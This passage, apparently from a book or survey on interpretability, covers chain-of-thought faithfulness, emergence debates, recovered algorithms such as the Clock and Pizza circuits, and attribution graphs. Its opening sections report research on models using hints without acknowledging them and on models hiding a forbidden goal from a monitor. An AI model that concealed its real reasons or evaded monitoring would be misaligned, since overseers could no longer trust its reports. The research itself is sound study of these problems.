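The judge's overall figure is about 70%, far above the rates from 2025. This doesn't show that reasoning has become more honest by that amount, because the models and the scoring are different. When the hint is someone's opinion, the gap between the columns is more than 43 points. A chain might note that a professor favours C and then argue for C as if the remark had played no part, and whether that counts as mentioning the hint depends on the scoring criteria. Some models also did much worse than the average. By the judge's count, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the appeal to consistency in only 16.7% of cases.

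### When the task needs the text

A common reply is that these hints are too easy. A model can copy a professor's answer in a single pass without mentioning it in its written reasoning. If using the hint took a long calculation, the model would have to write the calculation down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in 2025 with clues that took substantial reasoning to use, and found that the written reasoning almost always revealed them. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that year that models had difficulty hiding a forbidden goal from a monitor when the goal required written reasoning, though the models could do so with substantial help.

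He and colleagues turned part of this reply into a theorem. If someone replaces a model's finished chain with dots or a copy of the question before the model answers, it can do no better than the best constant-depth circuit, however it was trained. On their version of the five-cup problem, the model can then only guess, provided TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The accuracy of their small models did fall to chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers erased their chains.

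The mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a finished chain usually contains the answer. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. So the final pass needs some of the text, but perhaps little more than one intact sentence. The models could not find the answer without the chain, which suggests that writing it was necessary but doesn't show which sentences mattered.

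Text can be necessary to a model's reasoning without being readable. A model could track the ball by writing "red, blue, green, white" instead of "2, 3, 4, 5", and the theorem would still apply. Most chains of thought are readable because models learn from human writing, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that further training will keep them readable.

Even a readable chain that accurately reports the model's steps leaves out how the model chose each one. That hardly matters for the cups, since anyone can check that swapping places 2 and 3 moves the ball from 2 to 3. It also hardly matters for a mathematical proof, since the theorem holds if every line follows from the ones before, however the model found the proof. The omission matters much more when a bank's model rejects an applicant and gives a good reason, because that reason may not be what decided the case.

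### What people say about their own reasons

People have the same difficulty. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the rightmost and only 12% the leftmost. None of them named position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders, given only a description of a situation, often guessed the same reasons the participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour from general ideas about what makes someone act, without observing the process that produced it.

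Turpin's models behaved much like the shoppers. Position on the page influenced their choices, but their explanations gave a plausible reason instead. Language models are trained on an enormous number of human explanations, so they have many plausible reasons to draw on.

The shoppers, though, explained a choice they had already made, so their words could not have caused it. A model produces its chain of thought before its answer, and the chain is part of the input for that answer. This is closer to working out a long multiplication on paper, where the written digits are part of the calculation. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that what people say while working on a problem is often reliable evidence of what they are attending to, and more reliable than explanations they give later. Models are also easier to test than people, because a researcher can delete or alter a chain and run the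 same model again from the same point.

The comparison with the shoppers fits best when someone asks a model how it reached an answer it has already given. For example, a language model asked how it added two numbers may describe carrying the one, the method taught in school, even though its neurons computed the sum differently.

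## What it means to say that networks are grown and abilities emerge

When a language model gives a wrong account of how it added two numbers, no programmer can correct it from memory, because the method came from training and nobody wrote it. People often describe this by saying that neural networks are grown and that their abilities emerge. "Grown" is a fair description of how networks come about, but "emerge" has several meanings, only one of which would make a network impossible to explain.

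### Grown, not crafted

The phrase "grown, not crafted" comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Lawfare, a law and security site, lists the idea among the core sources of danger in the book. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea only to the trained network and grant that the training code is ordinary and readable.

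*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts trained networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to the paper, Deep Blue's engineers could have told you what every number in it meant, and had some idea of how changing a number would change its play. The claim is that they understood the reasons for its play, even though they couldn't predict its moves without running it. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

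In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He credits the phrase to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who has spent years studying the insides of networks. AI developers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but not the exact shape of the plant. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Olah compared the architecture to a scaffold and the training objective to the light a plant grows towards.

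In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah makes the point more exactly by comparing training with ordinary programming. Programmers start with a design document, write source code that people can read, and use a compiler to turn it into a binary, the instructions that a processor runs. Training goes straight from an objective to weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

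Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (research that tries to recover a network's algorithm from its weights and activity), write that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In more detail, the division looks roughly like this:

| | Developers choose | Training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The number and kind of layers | Which parts take on which jobs |
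| Data | Sources, filters and proportions | What the network retains |
| Objective | Which errors or rewards count | The method that lowers the error |
| Weights | How to draw the random starting values and how far to move them | The final value of every weight |

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that the metaphor doesn't specify what is missing from researchers' understanding. He says they can't fully explain why training a network to predict text gives it other abilities, and mostly can't explain how particular weights carry out those abilities. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that was trained to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes and turns out to have learned to drive. Its owner can inspect every cog and still not know which ones steer.

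### How much developers decide

One objection is that the right-hand column of the table makes developers sound too passive. The linguist Emily Bender (2025) stresses in lecture slides that even collecting data takes decisions at every point, such as where to collect it, how to filter it, which labels to use and who applies them. These decisions have large effects. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues trained three models with 6.9 billion weights each on differently filtered text and showed that filtering can keep out knowledge related to dangerous biology. Chan and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that the networks learned to use examples in their input only if items came in bursts and many items were rare. When the same content was spread evenly, the networks stored the answers in their weights instead.

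Later training stages are even more deliberate, because developers can choose a behaviour and train the model to show it. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, said on the same Lex Fridman Podcast episode that the model was trained in how to explain the limits of a relationship between a person and an AI, such as the fact that Claude would not remember the conversation.

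Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, take the objection furthest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that evolution acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training acts on every weight. They think training is more like an upbringing, since a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too. On this view, anyone who knows the data and the objective can predict much of the resulting behaviour.

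This seems largely right for situations that resemble the training data, which is why companies can sell these systems. It is less reassuring for unfamiliar situations because, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiment, a vast number of functions can fit the training data perfectly and still differ on new cases. The developers don't choose among these functions item by item.

The argument is also about behaviour, while the lack of source code is about mechanism. We can predict the child's opinion without knowing which neurons hold it. Adjusting every weight also doesn't mean having a reason for each one. In the worked example at the start, training raised a weight from 0.5 to 0.58 because that would reduce the error. It would be hard to write a more informative code comment for that number, and a large network has billions of weights, each adjusted many thousands of times.

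Networks are designed in the way a crop variety is. A breeder who selects for sweetness gets sweet fruit, often without knowing which genes are responsible. A commenter on the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* similarly groups trained networks with plant varieties and most medicines. All are engineered, but usually no one can readily explain why they behave as they do, as someone could for bridges, planes or the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system).

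### Three meanings of "emergent"

Amodei calls the mechanisms inside a network "emergent", meaning that nobody put them in by hand. Others call an ability emergent if nobody predicted it. Philosophers sometimes use the word in a much stronger sense, for a property of a whole that nobody could derive even from complete knowledge of its parts.

One of these meanings can apply without the other. When someone trains a tiny network on XOR, nobody sets the weights by hand, but we know in advance what the network will compute. A person chose every step of the halving-and-tripling rule, yet the long climb it produces from 27 is still surprising.

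Emergence got its slogan from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson argued that although everything obeys the laws of elementary particles, nobody could in practice reconstruct sciences such as chemistry and biology from those laws, because each level of organisation needs its own concepts. Philosophers now call a property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts but is surprising or can be found only by working through the whole process. A strongly emergent property doesn't follow from the parts at all. David Chalmers, who helped make the distinction standard, thinks consciousness is the only clear example of strong emergence.

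Nothing a trained network outputs is strongly emergent, because anyone with the weights and the input can calculate the output by arithmetic. Commercial systems usually pick each token with a random draw, but a known rule sets the odds. The calculation is far too long to serve as an explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare explaining a network at this level to explaining a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels turn at different speeds, in terms of quantum fields. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, they still call it increasingly unlikely that intelligence could never be understood, even in principle.

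Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word "emergence" for something closer to Anderson's use. They require, at minimum, a shorter description that leaves out the small parts and still predicts what happens. For example, a few bulk quantities are enough to predict how water flows through a pipe, without tracking every molecule. If a network's ability were emergent in this sense, it would be easier to explain than the weights suggest, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually imply when they call networks emergent.

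They doubt that language models have shown this kind of emergence. Water molecules are all alike and follow the same simple rules, so the structure in a flow doesn't have to be built in. In a network, training has adjusted each weight individually to fit a huge amount of human text, so the structure may have come from the text. Their best candidate is a small transformer trained on legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal picture of the board. But they note that a later study described this picture as a large collection of rules of thumb.

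### Abilities that appear suddenly

The dispute that made "emergence" a common word in AI is about whether new abilities can be predicted. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Adding three-digit numbers became a standard example. According to Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

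In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many such jumps come from the way people score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as right only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a right answer is the accuracy per symbol multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy per symbol | Chance of ten right in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
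| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising accuracy per symbol from 0.50 to 0.80 barely raises the score, while the smaller step from 0.80 to 0.99 raises it by about 80 percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that a test with a pass mark has a similar effect, because a hidden score can rise steadily with model size while the published result changes suddenly from fail to pass.

We can run the same arithmetic backwards to estimate per-digit accuracy from the addition figures. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Whole-answer accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling in model size at first and 19 later, while per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 and then 13, so the acceleration disappears when we count digits. Real errors aren't independent, since one missed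 carry can spoil several digits, and the comparison includes no model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so we can't tell how steep the rise was. But these three accuracies alone are weak evidence of a leap.

Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in their comparison, accuracy and exact match jump, while the probability the model gives to the right token improves smoothly and predictably. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer's group allowed that some jumps could be real and encouraged people to look for them inside the networks.

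Du and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against training loss, the average error in predicting text, instead of model size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This threshold still appeared with continuous measures, so the scoring rule can't have produced it.

Other evidence comes from following one network through its training. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from having more preceding text by comparing its error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th. This benefit changed abruptly within a short stretch of training, though the overall error had only a small bump. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that when the error of a BERT-family language model fell suddenly, the model acquired an internal structure that tracks grammar. Its scores on a grammar test improved only afterwards,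 and suppressing the structure delayed the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a training curve alone, because it links the ability to a structure inside the network.

Averages can make sudden changes look gradual, which is the opposite of how pass marks mislead. If a network learned a thousand skills, each in a single night but on different nights, its average error would fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that real training is partly like this. They grouped examples whose errors changed together, in arithmetic and in English text, and found abrupt breakthroughs that the overall curve had hidden.

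By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had concluded that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. The two need not happen at the same time, because in some small networks a general method builds up gradually before performance on new cases suddenly rises. Krakauer and colleagues add that even a real jump need not be emergence in their sense, since an ordinary program also fails every test until someone adds the last missing piece.

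This dispute matters less for explaining networks than its prominence suggests. Calling an ability "unpredicted" describes what people knew at the time, and a better measure can make the same ability predictable. But a good forecast does not reveal a mechanism. For example, people can use the smooth trend that Kaplan and colleagues found to forecast a larger model's error without knowing how the model works.

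### Working without source code

Because a trained network is grown, it comes with no text naming its parts and explaining what they are for. If it carries out an algorithm that people could follow, they have to recover that algorithm afterwards. Olah compares this to reverse engineering a binary, with the weights as the instructions and the numbers produced during a run as the contents of memory. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, since training need not divide a network into parts the way a programmer divides a program. Olah expects any interesting network to be harder to understand than the Linux kernel would be for someone who knew nothing about it, but he points out that biologists study cells without concluding that a hard problem must be impossible.

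The lack of source code doesn't show that an equally able system written by hand would have been readable. Unlike gardeners, researchers can save copies of a network during training and grow it again from any of them. When Frankle and colleagues restarted training from the same saved copy with different random noise, restarts from early copies could end in quite different solutions, while restarts from later copies ended in closely related ones. Barez and colleagues also cite work that trained language models from different random starting points and found that what they represented, and when they learned it, was largely consistent. So training is more regular than the metaphor of growth suggests, and an algorithm recovered from one network may well turn up in another. But the parts of a network that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same, so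 a correct description of one saved copy may need checking again after further training.

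## Learned algorithms that researchers have written down

The best-known algorithm that researchers have recovered from a network's weights does the kind of addition people do with clocks. Five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. This is called addition modulo 12, and any other whole number can replace 12. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

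### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Going by the sizes of its layers, the network has roughly 227,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

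Researchers call this late jump "grokking", after a word Robert Heinlein invented for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that the network turns each number into an angle. Modulo 7, each unit would be a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. Their sum is about 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, or two units. The full turn stands for 7 and drops out, so the answer is 2.

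The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle. It combines two angles A and B using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for the number 4. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the cosine and sine of 102.9°. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and a + b. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

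With 113 positions on the circle, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network solves this problem by using several circles at once. On each circle, adding 1 to a number moves it a different number of positions. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores on three such circles are:

| Candidate c | 1 position per unit | 2 positions per unit | 3 positions per unit | Total |
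|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Only the correct answer scores well on every circle, although a wrong answer may score fairly well on one. The trained network used five of the 56 circles available modulo 113.

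Nanda and colleagues tested their formula by intervening in the network, because a formula can resemble a network's output without being what the network computes. When they removed the five circles from the network's scores, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, the error fell by 70%, which suggests the rest was mostly noise. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula involving a single circle. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the error by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

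Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could also watch it form. They again removed the five circles, this time from copies of the network saved at different stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network didn't use the circles at all. Over the next 8,000, it came to depend on them for the training sums, while its results on unseen sums stayed poor. Training then cleared away the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The likely cause is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once the network has a method that works with smaller weights, this shrinking favours that method over memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

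It is less clear why training finds circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how different frequencies (circles) compete inside each neuron, with the random starting weights determining which one wins. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier work had not fully explained why this training data leads to circles.

### The Clock and the Pizza

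Not all networks that learn the same sums use this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called Nanda's algorithm the Clock. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight both numbers equally. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which the attention mechanism makes possible. The network with fixed attention used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

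The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. Modulo 7, four pairs add up to 2:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint, in units around the circle | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 4½ | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 4½ | 0.22 |

The two directions are half a turn apart, so all four midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which divides the disc into thin slices. It can do this with absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

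This method should have trouble with pairs like 3 and 6, whose midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with fixed attention. Its confidence in the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were, unlike the ordinary transformer's. The network got 33% of sums right with only one circle left and 91% with three, because different circles have trouble with different pairs.

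Changing the width of the network or the strength of its attention was enough to switch it from one algorithm to the other. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on nearly perfect circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Researchers who fully explain one network may therefore learn little about the next one trained on the same task.

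McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, see the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one method, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. On their account, each circle gives an approximate clue of this kind, and the network picks the answer that best fits all the clues. They compare the variants to programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

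Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock does not occur naturally. They examined hundreds of networks, as well as the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the published network's first layer combines the two numbers by adding their points, as the Pizza does. But *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks that score between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong's test, far above the 0.6 below which a network counts as Pizza. It also shows that a good fit can easily mislead, since the Pizza's formulas explain 81% of the variation in artificial Clock outputs and the Clock's formulas do equally well on artificial Pizza outputs.

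Much of this disagreement is about the level of description. In all these accounts, the network represents numbers by a few frequencies and combines the evidence from each. They differ on the steps in between, and predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong would require knowing those steps.

A network can also look more complicated than it is because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was an effect of looking for the patterns of addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

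| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Writing each number as a power of 3 turns multiplication modulo 7 into addition. For example, 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7. Once the researchers relabelled the numbers by their powers, they could see that the network used only a few frequencies and was doing addition again. Mathematicians have known this method for centuries, but the researchers still had to think of relabelling the numbers before they could recognize what the network was doing.

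### Rival explanations of the same networks

A harder task of this kind is combining shuffles of the five cups. There are 120 ways to shuffle them, and a network can learn to take any two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues extended Nanda's account to this task. They proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the two matrices, much as the Clock combines two rotations. Stander and colleagues studied the same task and type of network in 2024 but concluded instead that the network sorts shuffles into classes, such as all those that move the first cup to third place, and that each neuron helps to rule out one class of answers.

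Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 such networks and found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. Neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication, and the classes that Stander and colleagues described allow many choices of weights that give wrong answers.

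Wu and colleagues found a more specific pattern. Its most common form uses five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and a shuffle only rearranges these points. The pattern needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, so it needs at least 25 neurons. This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues had seen networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The rarer kind needs ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

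Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by using each one to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The account based on classes gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues' own account gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of them, but none for roughly half. Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the pattern, so how they work remains partly unexplained. They accept that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an account, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also took the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support their account and repeated them on a network that could not have worked that way. The results still seemed to support the account, so the interventions had not been a demanding test of it.

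The two earlier accounts were incomplete, but even a complete account may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm passed the usual causal tests, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

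The earlier XOR network illustrates how this happens. Its first neuron outputs the number of ones in the input, which for yes-or-no inputs always equals OR plus AND. Both descriptions are correct, and no experiment with those four inputs could decide between them. This matters little for predicting the network's answers to inputs of that kind, but more for predicting what it will do with unfamiliar inputs, where descriptions that agreed so far can differ.

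### Addition in language models

The networks described so far each learned a single task. A language model learns addition along with everything else, so it isn't obvious where in its weights to look for it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, like a number line wound into a spring. The position along the spring gives a number's size, and the position around it gives something like its last digit. They proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock, and supported this by intervening on the helix.

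Nikankin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. No single neuron is reliable, but their combined effect gives the right answer the highest score, which they called a "bag of heuristics". Even the individual rules are somewhat untidy. They labelled one neuron as favouring results from 4 to 6 and results that match "005". It most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05", but next come 948 and 891, which fit neither label.

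The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 follows a simple rule of thumb, but its response also repeats every ten numbers, like a position on a circle with ten steps. Many such rules of thumb could together carry out something close to the Clock.

Anthropic has traced how one of its commercial models adds numbers. It introduced the method in March 2025 in its research publication, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The method replaces the model's neurons with features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as a pattern across many neurons. For a single prompt, it then produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

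For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had two main paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer and arrived at something near 92. The other worked out only that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. The model had learned to add and to describe addition from different evidence, since written explanations cover the school method rather than the paths inside a network.

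Beckmann and Queloz see this use of several different mechanisms at once as a main difference between language models and human thinking. It also makes an explanation longer, because describing one path correctly doesn't rule out others. The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were mostly successes. Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, and understanding it took a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words.

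Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer to describing a general method. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Researchers already knew that the model arranges the months in a circle, and the work on modular addition suggested that it might answer by rotating August six positions.

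To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's activity from one prompt to another. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the question had been. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14. Copying from questions about months into sums gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made the model more likely to name a month. The model did represent the months in a circle but did not use that circle for the addition, so finding a structure inside a network does not show what the network uses it for.

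Most of the addition happens in 28 neurons of one layer, about 0.2% of that layer, and the model uses the same ones to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For 14, the group with period 2 indicates an even number and the group with period 5 indicates a remainder of 4 after division by 5, which together determine the last digit. Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

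The account also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the model got a question wrong, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it into the answer. For "twenty months after October", for example, it computed 30 but did not turn it into June. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the model makes this conversion. They also had to amplify the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the network influence the result. They tested only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

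### Counting characters

Another Anthropic study, published in October 2025, examined how a model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. The model has to determine when the next word will no longer fit, but it receives tokens rather than letters and has to infer the width from earlier lines.

The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a running count of the characters in the current line, which it represents as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that the two match when the end of the line is near. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one head does. The model then compares that space with the length of the next word.

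This account led to a test that researchers would have been unlikely to think of without it. The heads find the start of a line by looking for the last line break, and the researchers suspected that other symbols could interfere with this. Inserting the characters "@@", which mark positions in some computer files, disrupted the model's estimate of where the line should end.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes what appears to be a related skill in a different model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. Some of its attention heads track how much of a requested sentence length is left, and the model uses the same heads when it has to infer the length. As with the 28 addition neurons, researchers who had explained one task found the same mechanism in others, so the effort of explaining a network need not grow in proportion to the number of things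 it can do.

### What each explanation took

These successes all involve narrow tasks with known right answers. Modular addition has 12,769 possible inputs, the shuffles have 14,400, and Feucht and colleagues used only 288 combinations of a month and a number of months. These tasks are small enough for researchers to check an explanation against every case. Researchers also knew in advance what a good method would look like. Mathematicians had studied rotations and shuffles long before anyone trained a network on them, but no comparable theory exists for judging whether a joke is funny.

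Researchers also did most of the analysis by hand. Nanda and colleagues, who studied a one-layer network trained on a single task, wrote that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that larger models would need automated methods.

Even a very small network can be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, published a collection of tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. It identifies which of three numbers is the second largest, with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers failed to understand a network of 432 weights that does the same for ten numbers, although it has less than 1/500 as many weights as Nanda's network.

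The researchers did make some progress on this network. Five of its 16 neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest when one particular number is left out. The researchers learned enough from this to build a network by hand that has 22 neurons and is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the original. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match them to parts of their own design.

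This result is partly due to ARC's standard, which requires an explanation from which one can calculate the network's accuracy at least as efficiently as by trying random inputs. An account that identifies the right mechanism but ignores small deviations may fail this standard, because the deviations affect the accuracy. The task also matters, because finding the second-largest number has no symmetry as useful as the one in modular addition. There, raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 never changes the answer, which allows a few circles to describe the whole network. ARC thinks that networks with a few hundred weights will probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully explain one with billions.

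## How far a large network can be read part by part

ARC's researchers couldn't fully explain a network of 432 weights, so nobody is likely to work through billions of weights the same way. People who study large models usually begin with the easier task of finding and labeling parts of the network that each stand for something. But researchers disagree about what those parts are.

### Neurons and directions

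The neuron is the obvious part to label. Around 2020, Olah and others at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, by looking at which pictures made each neuron respond. *Curve Detectors*, a paper from that project, reports that every vision model the team explored in detail had neurons that detect curves. The team hoped that if every neuron and the connections between them had meanings, people could eventually reverse engineer a whole network.

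Many neurons were harder to label. One in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, Anthropic found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

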